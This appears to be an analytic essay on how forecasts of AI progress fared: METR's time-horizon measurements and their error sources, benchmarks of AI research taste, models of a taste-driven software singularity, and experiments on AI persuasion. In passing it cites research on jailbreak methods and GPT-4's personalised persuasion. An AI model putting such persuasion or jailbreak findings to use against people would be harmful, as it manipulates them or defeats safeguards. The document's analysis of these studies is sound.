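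But METR reports that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the hidden evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether this evidence is independent of the public index or largely reflects the same trend. If it does reflect the same trend, counting both would move a forecast too far.

The effect of trust on a forecast can be estimated. A forecaster might give a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if AI is really speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and a 15% chance if the true figure is nearer 1.2. If the forecaster considers the two figures equally likely, the overall forecast is 37.5%. With 80% confidence in the higher figure, it is 51%. Reading the redacted pages might therefore move the forecast by 10 or 15 percentage points, which is a large change but smaller than the 45-point gap between the two cases.

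The two parts of METR's conclusion also deserve different weight. Outsiders can partly check the claim that progress has sped up, because the index figures are public and even the estimate for all developers is 1.4. They can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra points out. Some of the simple extrapolations depend only on the faster pace, whatever caused it, and those are a sound reason to move a forecast earlier. A forecast that the acceleration will reinforce itself depends much more on the 80%, and a forecaster who hasn't seen the reasons for that number should keep a wide range around it.

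Later releases will partly test whether Anthropic's pace has really doubled. If it has, the company's public models should keep rising above the trend of 2024 and 2025. However, METR's analysis estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times before it added the latest internal models and about 1.9 times afterwards, so public models already give an incomplete picture. If companies withhold more of their best systems, flat public scores could mean either slower progress or more secrecy.

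## How well was long-horizon autonomy forecast?

Forecasts of long-horizon autonomy can be compared with results most clearly, because a measure appeared while people were already making them. Forecasters can now check their numbers, although people still disagree about how well the measure reflects work inside a real company.

### Horizons before there was a measure

People proposed describing AI by the length of its tasks before there was any data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) mentions two earlier versions of the idea. One was in a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who predicted when AI would transform the world by estimating how much computing power companies would need to train such a system. One input was the "effective horizon length" of the tasks the AI had to learn, which is roughly how long it must work before anyone can tell whether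 it is doing well. People can judge a predicted word at once but may need months to judge a business decision, so learning to make business decisions takes far more computing power. Nobody knew which length was right, so Cotra considered a range from seconds to years.

In 2023, the researcher Richard Ngo proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that beats most human experts at most tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-hour AGI, for example, would beat most experts who had an hour per task. METR later chose a much lower bar for a one-hour horizon, which requires only a 50% success rate and doesn't require the system to outperform people.

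Forecasters could discuss both ideas but had no measurement to check them against. To test a claim like "AI will manage day-long tasks by 2026", someone had to collect tasks, find out how long they take people, and run AI systems on the same ones.

### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa and colleagues did this in March 2025 with 170 tasks. The 66 shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and the remaining seven are eight-hour research engineering problems from RE-Bench. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a slow program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

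METR timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, so a single slow attempt has less influence than in an ordinary average. Where METR has no usable times, it uses an estimate.

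AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually several times each, and a program scores every attempt. METR fits a curve to each system's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and σ is the S-shaped function that Epoch AI also uses in its capability index. The values of h and β are the ones that fit best. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

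For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR (2026) found a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. With these values, the curve gives Opus 4.6 an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour one. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β) ≈ 12 hours × 0.099 ≈ 71 minutes

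These percentages are averages over many tasks of the same length. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot each leading system's 50% horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points from 2019 to 2025 lay close to a straight line, which means horizons grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months. The best system in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of roughly an hour.

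METR's choice of curve is a matter of convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to mathematical programming puzzles and also tried a curve on which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. Both curves put the AI systems in nearly the same order and gave roughly similar horizons.

### Twenty months of growth

The trend gives a simple forecast:

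future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months / doubling time)

A time horizon of one hour in March 2025 that doubled every seven months would reach about 7 hours (2^(20/7)) by November 2026, 20 months later. That month, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Growing from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months.

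The forecast was too low by a factor of almost four, although Kwa and colleagues had noted from the data available in March 2025 that growth might have accelerated in 2024. A forecaster who therefore assumed a doubling every four months would have predicted 32 hours. That would have been bold, since it meant relying on about a year of faster growth rather than the longer record since 2019.

The comparison between 1 hour and 27 is rough because METR used new and harder tasks in November. Changing the tasks can alter the measured horizon a lot. When METR enlarged its original set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. If forecasters had been asked whether any AI released by September 2025 would have a horizon above three hours, the correct answer would have been "no" on the original tasks but "yes" on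 the enlarged set, because of GPT-5, which came out that August. Costa's audit found that differences among seven systems widened in the same way.

The lengths of long tasks are also less reliable. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. According to Newsroom America, METR estimates that the tasks it added in November would take people far longer still. If those estimates are 50% too high, the 27-hour horizon is really 18 hours.

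Even so, whether horizons double every seven months or every 3.6 months matters a great deal for planning. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that horizons would pass a month of human work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 27 hours in November 2026 to 167 hours takes about 2.6 more doublings, which at 3.6 months each would be complete around September 2027.

### Forecasts made with the chart in hand

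Once METR's chart existed, forecasters could predict its numbers directly. Some of the boldest forecasts in 2025 were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant eight-hour horizons by August of that year. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days, but without the jump that the arguments had suggested.

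*AI 2027* included a projection in which the task lengths AI could handle grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025), pointed out that this projection reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes in August. Two months after the end of 2025, Opus 4.6 still had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. Part of the miss came from the error in the published trajectory that Lifland and Kokotajlo later acknowledged.

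In 2026, forecasters were more often too cautious. The LEAP panel's forecast for the end of the year is close to the 3.2 hours that results from extending the old seven-month doubling time for ten months from Opus 4.6's 71 minutes. METR's results had almost reached the panel's forecast before the survey closed. METR had already published a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, which would have given almost six hours.

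On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra went higher because growth seemed to have sped up. Opus 4.6's 12-hour result came the next month. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and guessed that horizons would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them.

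| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend | March 2025 | 7 hours by November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | 71 minutes in February 2026 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November, on new tasks |
| LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | About 3.5 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 11 May |
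| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November, on new tasks |

Taken at face value, November's figure of 27 hours makes Cotra's January forecast look very good and the March correction look like an overreaction. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result that prompted the correction was consistent with Opus 4.6 being only slightly ahead of its predecessor. But Cotra also had other evidence: Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and agents had written a working C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

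The March guess was also about the kind of task in METR's existing set. A system with a 27-hour horizon on harder tasks might have a much longer horizon on the existing ones, but the set has no tasks over about 30 hours with which to measure it. So we can't say which of Cotra's two forecasts was better, even though both were about a number that METR publishes.

### How firm are the numbers?

METR's March 2026 analysis looked for the main sources of error in its own horizons, and found that several of them matter most for the best systems:

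| Source of error | Effect on recent systems' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives |
| Including tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them, little change for most others |
| Errors in the tasks' lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from no change to 60% |

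In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved. On METR's curve, a system that can do long tasks should almost never fail very short ones. Opus 4.6 occasionally did, and the curve can fit those failures only by being shallower throughout. A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

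There are also few tasks in the range that matters at any one time. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, points out that the leading systems' horizons rose from one hour to four that year, and that METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. Its author considered this far too few to support large conclusions about when AGI would arrive or which company was ahead.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is unaffected. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times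 moved them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

An error that grows with task length would also change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating recent growth. ErnestScribbler's check also doesn't cover changes to the tasks themselves, which can have a larger effect. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

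METR's curve also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In their October 2026 reanalysis, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard. Their model better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. It also substantially changed the horizon estimates for several systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

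This is a smaller problem for the trend than it might seem, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each system's underlying ability at the tasks without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's line may therefore be a good record of AI's ability at software tasks, even if minutes of human work are not quite the right unit.

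The more serious problem is that nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. If it levels off again, horizons could jump from a few days to several months after a modest improvement in AI. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while AI keeps improving at the same rate.

Cotra suggests that difficulty may level off as tasks get longer, because long projects are easier to divide. Managers routinely split a year-long project into pieces that take a few weeks, whereas ten people can't usefully share an hour of debugging. Once AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might divide up a project of any size while others do the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might be a two-month task. METR tries to exclude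 work that divides too easily, so it would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### What happens inside the companies

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. METR warns against this reading, partly because AI agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

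AI companies have begun to publish data that allow a more direct check. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents finished, without any help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them, up from 23% in March. That record implies a 50% horizon of two to three hours on OpenAI's own work, about a tenth of the 27 hours that METR reported for public models on METR's tasks.

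At 80% success, Naam calculated an even larger gap, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. The horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as either company's. Naam also reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend, so the gap is widening.

Some of the gap comes from Naam's method. He compared the companies' data with horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR, and converting the index to horizons magnifies any error in it.

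A larger part of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a task, because its AI agents are new to it too. On a few of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks would take its own researchers that long, many of them could count as tasks of 10 hours or more on METR's scale. Dividing Naam's factor of 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a factor of roughly 2 to 7. This adjustment helps in judging whether METR's measurements are wrong, but not in estimating how much of a researcher's work AI can take over, because the right unit for that is the researcher's own hours.

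The 80% threshold also makes the gap look larger, because some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis that needs missing data, or for an improvement that no method can deliver. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent with Opus 4.6's curve would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would fall from 71 minutes to 7 minutes. Its 50% horizon would fall only from 12 hours to between 6 and 7 hours. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

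In METR's original data, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore argues for comparing AI's success rate with people's at each task length, instead of with a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%. On that measure, AI would look closer to human level on long tasks, and its progress might fit a faster-than-exponential curve. However, METR gives the human success rates little weight because the participants lacked strong incentives to finish the longest tasks.

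These replies narrow the gap but probably don't close it. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capability index.

OpenAI's figures are less discouraging about the speed of progress. The odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23/77 to 46/54, an increase of about 2.85 times. On a curve with Opus 4.6's slope, this corresponds to a horizon almost six times as long:

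2.85^(1/0.6) ≈ 5.7

That is about two and a half doublings in at most eight months, at least as fast as METR's trend. On a steeper curve with a β of 1, horizons would have grown less than threefold, doubling roughly every five months. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which slope is right for its tasks, so the rise from 23% to 46% fits either METR's current pace or a somewhat slower one.

Staff also probably did not delegate the same kinds of task in both periods. As agents improve, people tend to trust them with harder and vaguer work, which holds the success rate down. For example, agents might have gone from 30% to 70% on clearly specified tasks, and from 5% to 25% on vague ones. If the share of clear tasks meanwhile fell from 72% to 47%, the overall success rate would have risen from 23% to 46%. With the original mix of tasks, it would have reached 57%.

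The bias could be in the opposite direction if staff learned which tasks agents do well and stopped delegating the rest. OpenAI could check by giving each new agent the same sample of tasks from March.

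## Can research taste be forecast?

Forecasters of long-horizon autonomy have had a trend to extrapolate since March 2025. Forecasters of research taste had nothing similar until October 2026, when two researchers published what they believed was the first benchmark to judge an AI system's choice of experiments by their results, separately from its coding. Before that, forecasters had to guess both how good AI's research taste was and how fast it was improving.

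### The parts of research taste

Research taste includes choosing problems, choosing experiments, predicting results and judging finished work. For example, a team that wants chatbots to make fewer factual mistakes first has to decide whether the problem is worth its time, then choose a few experiments out of the dozens it could run. An experienced researcher may be able to predict which of them will work. Afterwards, someone has to judge what the results mean and whether the finished paper matters.

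These skills don't always go together. Some critics are good at spotting weak papers but rarely have good ideas of their own. The skills also differ in how long it takes to find out whether a judgement was right. An experiment may produce a result within an hour, but it can take years to see whether a problem was a good choice, and the team never learns what it would have found if it had chosen another. Researchers have therefore built several tests of the other three skills, but hardly any of choosing problems.

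### Taste as a number

The AI Futures Model reduces research taste to one number, the average value a company gets from each experiment. A typical researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. Someone with a taste of 2 learns as much from 50 experiments as a typical researcher learns from 100.

The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the middle of the human range. In the model, each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount, about 1.5. The model places AI systems on the same scale, where they move up a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles and can pass the best humans. An AI system 9.3 standard deviations above a typical researcher would have a taste of about 51 (3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7), before applying the model's upper limit. Nobody knows whether experiments that much more valuable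 exist. Even within the human range, the evidence for the curve's shape includes a survey of only twelve people.

AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across the remaining researchers and the AIs that replaced the others. This average rises slowly while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, then quickly once everyone relies on the AI's choices. A plain average probably gives too little weight to the few best researchers, because they often set the direction for everyone else.

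### When better taste feeds on itself

AI with better taste can help to build better AI, which may then have better taste still. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas run out. In slightly simplified form, the model says:

growth rate of S ∝ taste × experiments / S^β

S is the efficiency of AI software, and β sets how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. If computing power and the number of experiments stay fixed and only taste can change, doubling S doubles effective compute, which raises taste by m doublings. Each doubling of S therefore multiplies the growth rate of S by 2^(m − β).

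If m is greater than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. If m is less than β, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

The table shows what happens if β is 0.4 and the first doubling of S takes six months. Both numbers are invented.

| AI's gain in taste per doubling of effective compute | m | Each doubling takes | S after one year | S after four years |
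|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of a standard deviation | 0.2 | 15% longer than the last | 3.7 times as high | About 50 times as high |
| Two thirds | 0.4 | As long as the last | 4 times as high | 256 times as high |
| One | 0.6 | 13% less time than the last | 4.5 times as high | Infinite, according to the equation |

Software can't become infinitely efficient, so something would stop the growth in the last row. But a threefold difference in one input determines whether improvement is fast but slowing or explosive. The three cases also look much the same after one year, when a forecaster would most like to tell them apart.

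When the AI Futures Project built the model, nobody had measured how fast AI's research taste improves. One set of Lifland's estimates gave a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity. Many of the simulations without one also reached superintelligence quickly. The median simulation took five years to get from an Automated Coder (AI that a company would choose over its human programmers) to superintelligence.

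### Can AI predict which idea will work?

Prediction is the easiest part of taste to test, because thousands of published papers already report which ideas worked. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. It removed the results and asked which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

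The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff, it chose correctly 77% of the time. Changing superficial features made little difference, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't lead it to choose that idea.

To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the AI system on 29 (64.4%), a difference of only seven pairs. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each judgement. Still, picking the best expert on each topic in hindsight raised human accuracy to only 60%. If human accuracy is this low, an AI system can exceed it and still be a poor guide to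 which experiments are worth running.

Models without the special training scored about 50%. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but it may reflect some real knowledge. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and an answer that changed with the order counted as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score only 25%.

Published papers are also an unusual sample of ideas, because researchers often don't publish their failures. Wen and colleagues therefore tested their system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right (63.6%). Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in twelve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses public leaderboards to collect more pairs and trains much smaller models on them.

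### How good are AI's own ideas?

The unpublished ideas came from a project by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto that compared AI's research ideas with experts' ideas. In their 2024 study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, more than 100 researchers either wrote ideas or rated them without knowing which came from AI. On average, the raters judged the AI's ideas more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

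In the 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, researchers carried out some of the ideas, and reviewers rated the results. Each idea took an average of 103 hours to carry out, according to Wen and colleagues. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than scores for the experts' ideas, and the AI's earlier lead disappeared. A forecaster who had treated the first ratings as a measure of research taste would have overestimated AI's progress. However, the experts had come up with their ideas on the spot, so these may not have been their best work, and the AI systems of 2024 are now far out of date.

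A system can also produce good individual ideas but keep returning to the same kind. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave language models the earlier papers that human researchers had built on and asked for a new motivation and method. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range than the humans'. A company that runs a hundred AI-designed experiments will learn less from them if most are variations on one idea.

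*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models read papers available in 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared these with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the papers' citations and 18% at matching their ideas. Their citations could be as varied as people's, and they could choose the same tasks and methods, but they rarely proposed the same specific plans.

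A low score on *IdeaTaste* doesn't necessarily mean poor research taste. If a field spends 2026 on an unproductive trend, an AI system that proposed something better would lose marks for it. The benchmark is a good test of whether AI can predict researchers' choices, but it can't identify an AI system whose choices are better than theirs.

### Do AI systems agree with expert judges?

Other tests have AI assess proposals, papers or arguments, and compare its judgments with human opinion. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI system. They discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the final benchmark includes only 92 pairs of proposals on which they were confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the benchmark's preferences 77% of the time. Anthropic's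 Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

With 92 pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance. Removing the doubtful pairs makes the answers more reliable, but it also removes many of the decisions where good taste would be most useful.

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge 300 published papers in six subjects. Each paper's "correct" score comes from a formula that gives about 45% of the weight to citations and journal prestige, and another 10% to the number of authors and countries involved. Models generally did better when they could look up data about a paper in academic databases, which is a useful skill but has little to do with recognising a good idea before anyone else has.

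METR's November 2026 tasks are closer to the work of AI researchers. The task on philosophical arguments probably uses the collection from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), since METR (2026) had evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on it in September. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes the collection as 287 positions with 763 critiques written by people. A human rater scored each critique on seven qualities, such as clarity, correctness and whether it attacks something central to the position. A model rates the same critiques and loses marks wherever its scores differ from the human's, with half the weight on overall quality.

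Researchers need research taste when no experiment can settle a question, for example when deciding whether an objection ruins a research plan or only requires a small change. METR found that models did worse than people. But a model that disagrees with the human rater for a good reason loses as many marks as one that misunderstood the argument.

In the other task, models designed new AI evaluations, which requires choosing what is worth measuring. METR's rating of the models rose within a year, although its staff found none of the designs useful. This may be because a design can be competent without being worth a busy researcher's time. For forecasting, the rating is more informative than the count of useful designs, because the count can stay at zero for years while the designs improve, then rise suddenly. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check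 tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Testing the choice of experiments

The October 2026 benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), runs experiments instead of relying on human opinion. It gives AI systems eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The system being tested only designs experiments and interprets results. The same separate AI agent writes the code in every run, so the tested system gains no advantage from being better at programming. Each attempt can use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours.

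Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem under the same limits, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading, and the best attempt became the human standard. An AI system's "compute multiplier" is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the AI needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the AI needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

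Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as an expert. Since December 2025, the best systems' multiplier had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

The AI Futures Model lacked this kind of measurement. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that their multiplier measures taste inside a leading AI company and that the recent trend continues.

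The trend is very uncertain. If the multiplier is 2.3 in September 2026 and doubles every three months, it reaches 37 a year later. The confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, which gives a range of about 12 to 300. If progress returned to the older rate of one doubling every 14 months, the multiplier would reach only about 4.

Jaffe and Sherburn's other measure, the quality of the final result regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The fitted trends imply that from December 2025 to September 2026 the compute multiplier grew eightfold, while final results became only about 1.5 times as good.

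The two trends are compatible because extra experiments usually bring smaller and smaller gains. If doubling the computing time improves an expert's result by only 10%, a model that gets results 10% better in the same time has a multiplier of about 2. The compute multiplier better suits the model's builders, who need to know how much computing time AI's taste saves. But the slower trend is more relevant to forecasting how good AI's discoveries will be.

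*TasteVal* also gives the system its problem, so it can't test how well the system chooses problems. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback, whereas an experiment at an AI company may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A system that learns well from many small experiments may not be as good at choosing a single large one.

### Will skill at checkable work carry over?

People who expect research taste to follow coding and mathematics think all three draw on the same general ability. Coding and taste might even differ only in the size of the decisions involved. Wen and colleagues' results offer some support. Training on the same 6,000 pairs from past research raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 25 percentage points, but raised that of the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo by only 9.

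However, GPT-3.5 Turbo's knowledge ended in September 2021, and Wen and colleagues suspect that this was part of the reason. If so, research taste goes out of date, because researchers learn what works from experiments in their field and the field moves on. An AI system that had learned everything in the published record might still need a steady supply of new results to keep its taste current.

Sceptics of carry-over emphasise that feedback on research directions is slow, so companies have little to train their models on. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that companies can't get around this by having AI or people judge the ideas, or by simulating research. It also reports that when models design experiments or suggest research ideas, the results often need major changes before anyone can use them. METR (2026) saw something similar when testing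 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

There is little direct evidence on whether gains carry over to other kinds of tasks. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark, when models worked without external tools, a setup that companies had not focused on in training. This suggests that gains may be limited to tasks similar to those companies train for, even when a computer can check the work. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a modest acceleration. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for properties of tasks that explain where AI does unusually well. It found little support for any of them and attributes this mostly to its method. METR's time-horizon tasks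 are also poorly suited to testing whether checkability matters, since a program can score nearly all of them.

AI's proofs of famous open problems show taste in choosing how to approach a problem, but not in choosing which problem to work on. A long proof requires many decisions about which approach to try and which intermediate result to aim for, and AI has made enough good ones to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. But mathematicians had already chosen the problem and knew that it mattered.

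A system can also make up for poor choices by trying more often, provided it can tell when an attempt has worked. Suppose a mathematician with excellent taste chooses approaches that each have a 20% chance of success, while an AI system's approaches each have a 1% chance. If the attempts are independent, the mathematician has an 87% chance of at least one success in nine tries. The AI system has the same chance in 200 tries, which may take it an afternoon. Nobody could tell from the finished proof alone which method produced it. The number of approaches the system abandoned would be better evidence of taste, and so would a conjecture of its own that mathematicians chose to spend years on.

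In AI research, a company can't run 200 experiments that each need a week on thousands of chips, so proofs are weaker evidence about choosing experiments of that size than about choosing small, quick ones. A forecaster has good reason to expect AI to match experts at choosing small, quick experiments well before it matches them at choosing problems, and to put a much wider range around the date for choosing problems.

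Researchers could test how much the delay matters by repeating the *TasteVal* contest with results that take an hour, a day, a week and a month to arrive. If AI's advantage over experts stayed about the same, there would be a much stronger case that it carries over to research decisions that take years to judge. If the advantage shrank steadily as the wait grew, forecasters could extrapolate the trend to those decisions.

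## What became of the forecasts about persuasion?

Researchers have run far more experiments on persuasion than on research taste. In one project, AI systems tried to change the minds of almost 77,000 participants. People still disagree about whether AI has become superhuman at persuasion, because they disagree about which result would show it.

### An order without dates

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites the remark to show that industry leaders worry about persuasive AI. As a forecast, it fails Tetlock's clairvoyant test because Altman gave an order of events without dates and defined neither ability. "Superhuman" could mean better than most people or better than anyone who has ever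 lived, and "persuasion" could mean a chat with a stranger or a national election campaign.

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario made a more concrete prediction, a flood of AI propaganda, which mostly didn't happen. This doesn't prove Altman wrong, because he predicted what AI would be able to do, not what people would do with persuasive AI.

### What an experiment can measure

Researchers most often measure persuasion by how much people's agreement with a statement changes, on a scale from 0 to 100, after a message or a chat. They compare the participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points is an average, and it doesn't mean that 10% of voters would switch sides. Everyone may have moved 10 points, or a fifth of the participants may have moved 50 while the rest didn't move.

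To call AI superhuman at persuasion, researchers also need people to do the same task, and the result depends on whom they recruit. They can contact participants again weeks or months later to see whether the change in opinion has lasted. They can also give participants the chance to sign a real petition or donate to a real charity, to see whether the conversation affects what people do as well as what they say.

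Influence at scale depends on more than any of these measures:

lasting influence = people reached × share who engage × effect of a conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Researchers pay participants to talk with the AI, so nearly all of them engage. A political campaign has to get voters' attention first, and those voters may also be hearing from its opponents' AI.

### From personal details to piles of facts

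Many early fears were about AI that tailors its arguments to each person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West (2025) studied this in debates with 900 participants, giving some of the GPT-4 and human persuaders personal information about their opponents. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a "success rate" of 64.4% when it had this information, and that its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human without it.

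These two figures appear to be the same result. If GPT-4 and the human were evenly matched, the odds would be 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, which as a probability is:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%

The 64.4% figure is how often GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human, not the share of people it won over. It compares an AI that had personal information with a human who had none, so the figure alone can't show how much the information helped.

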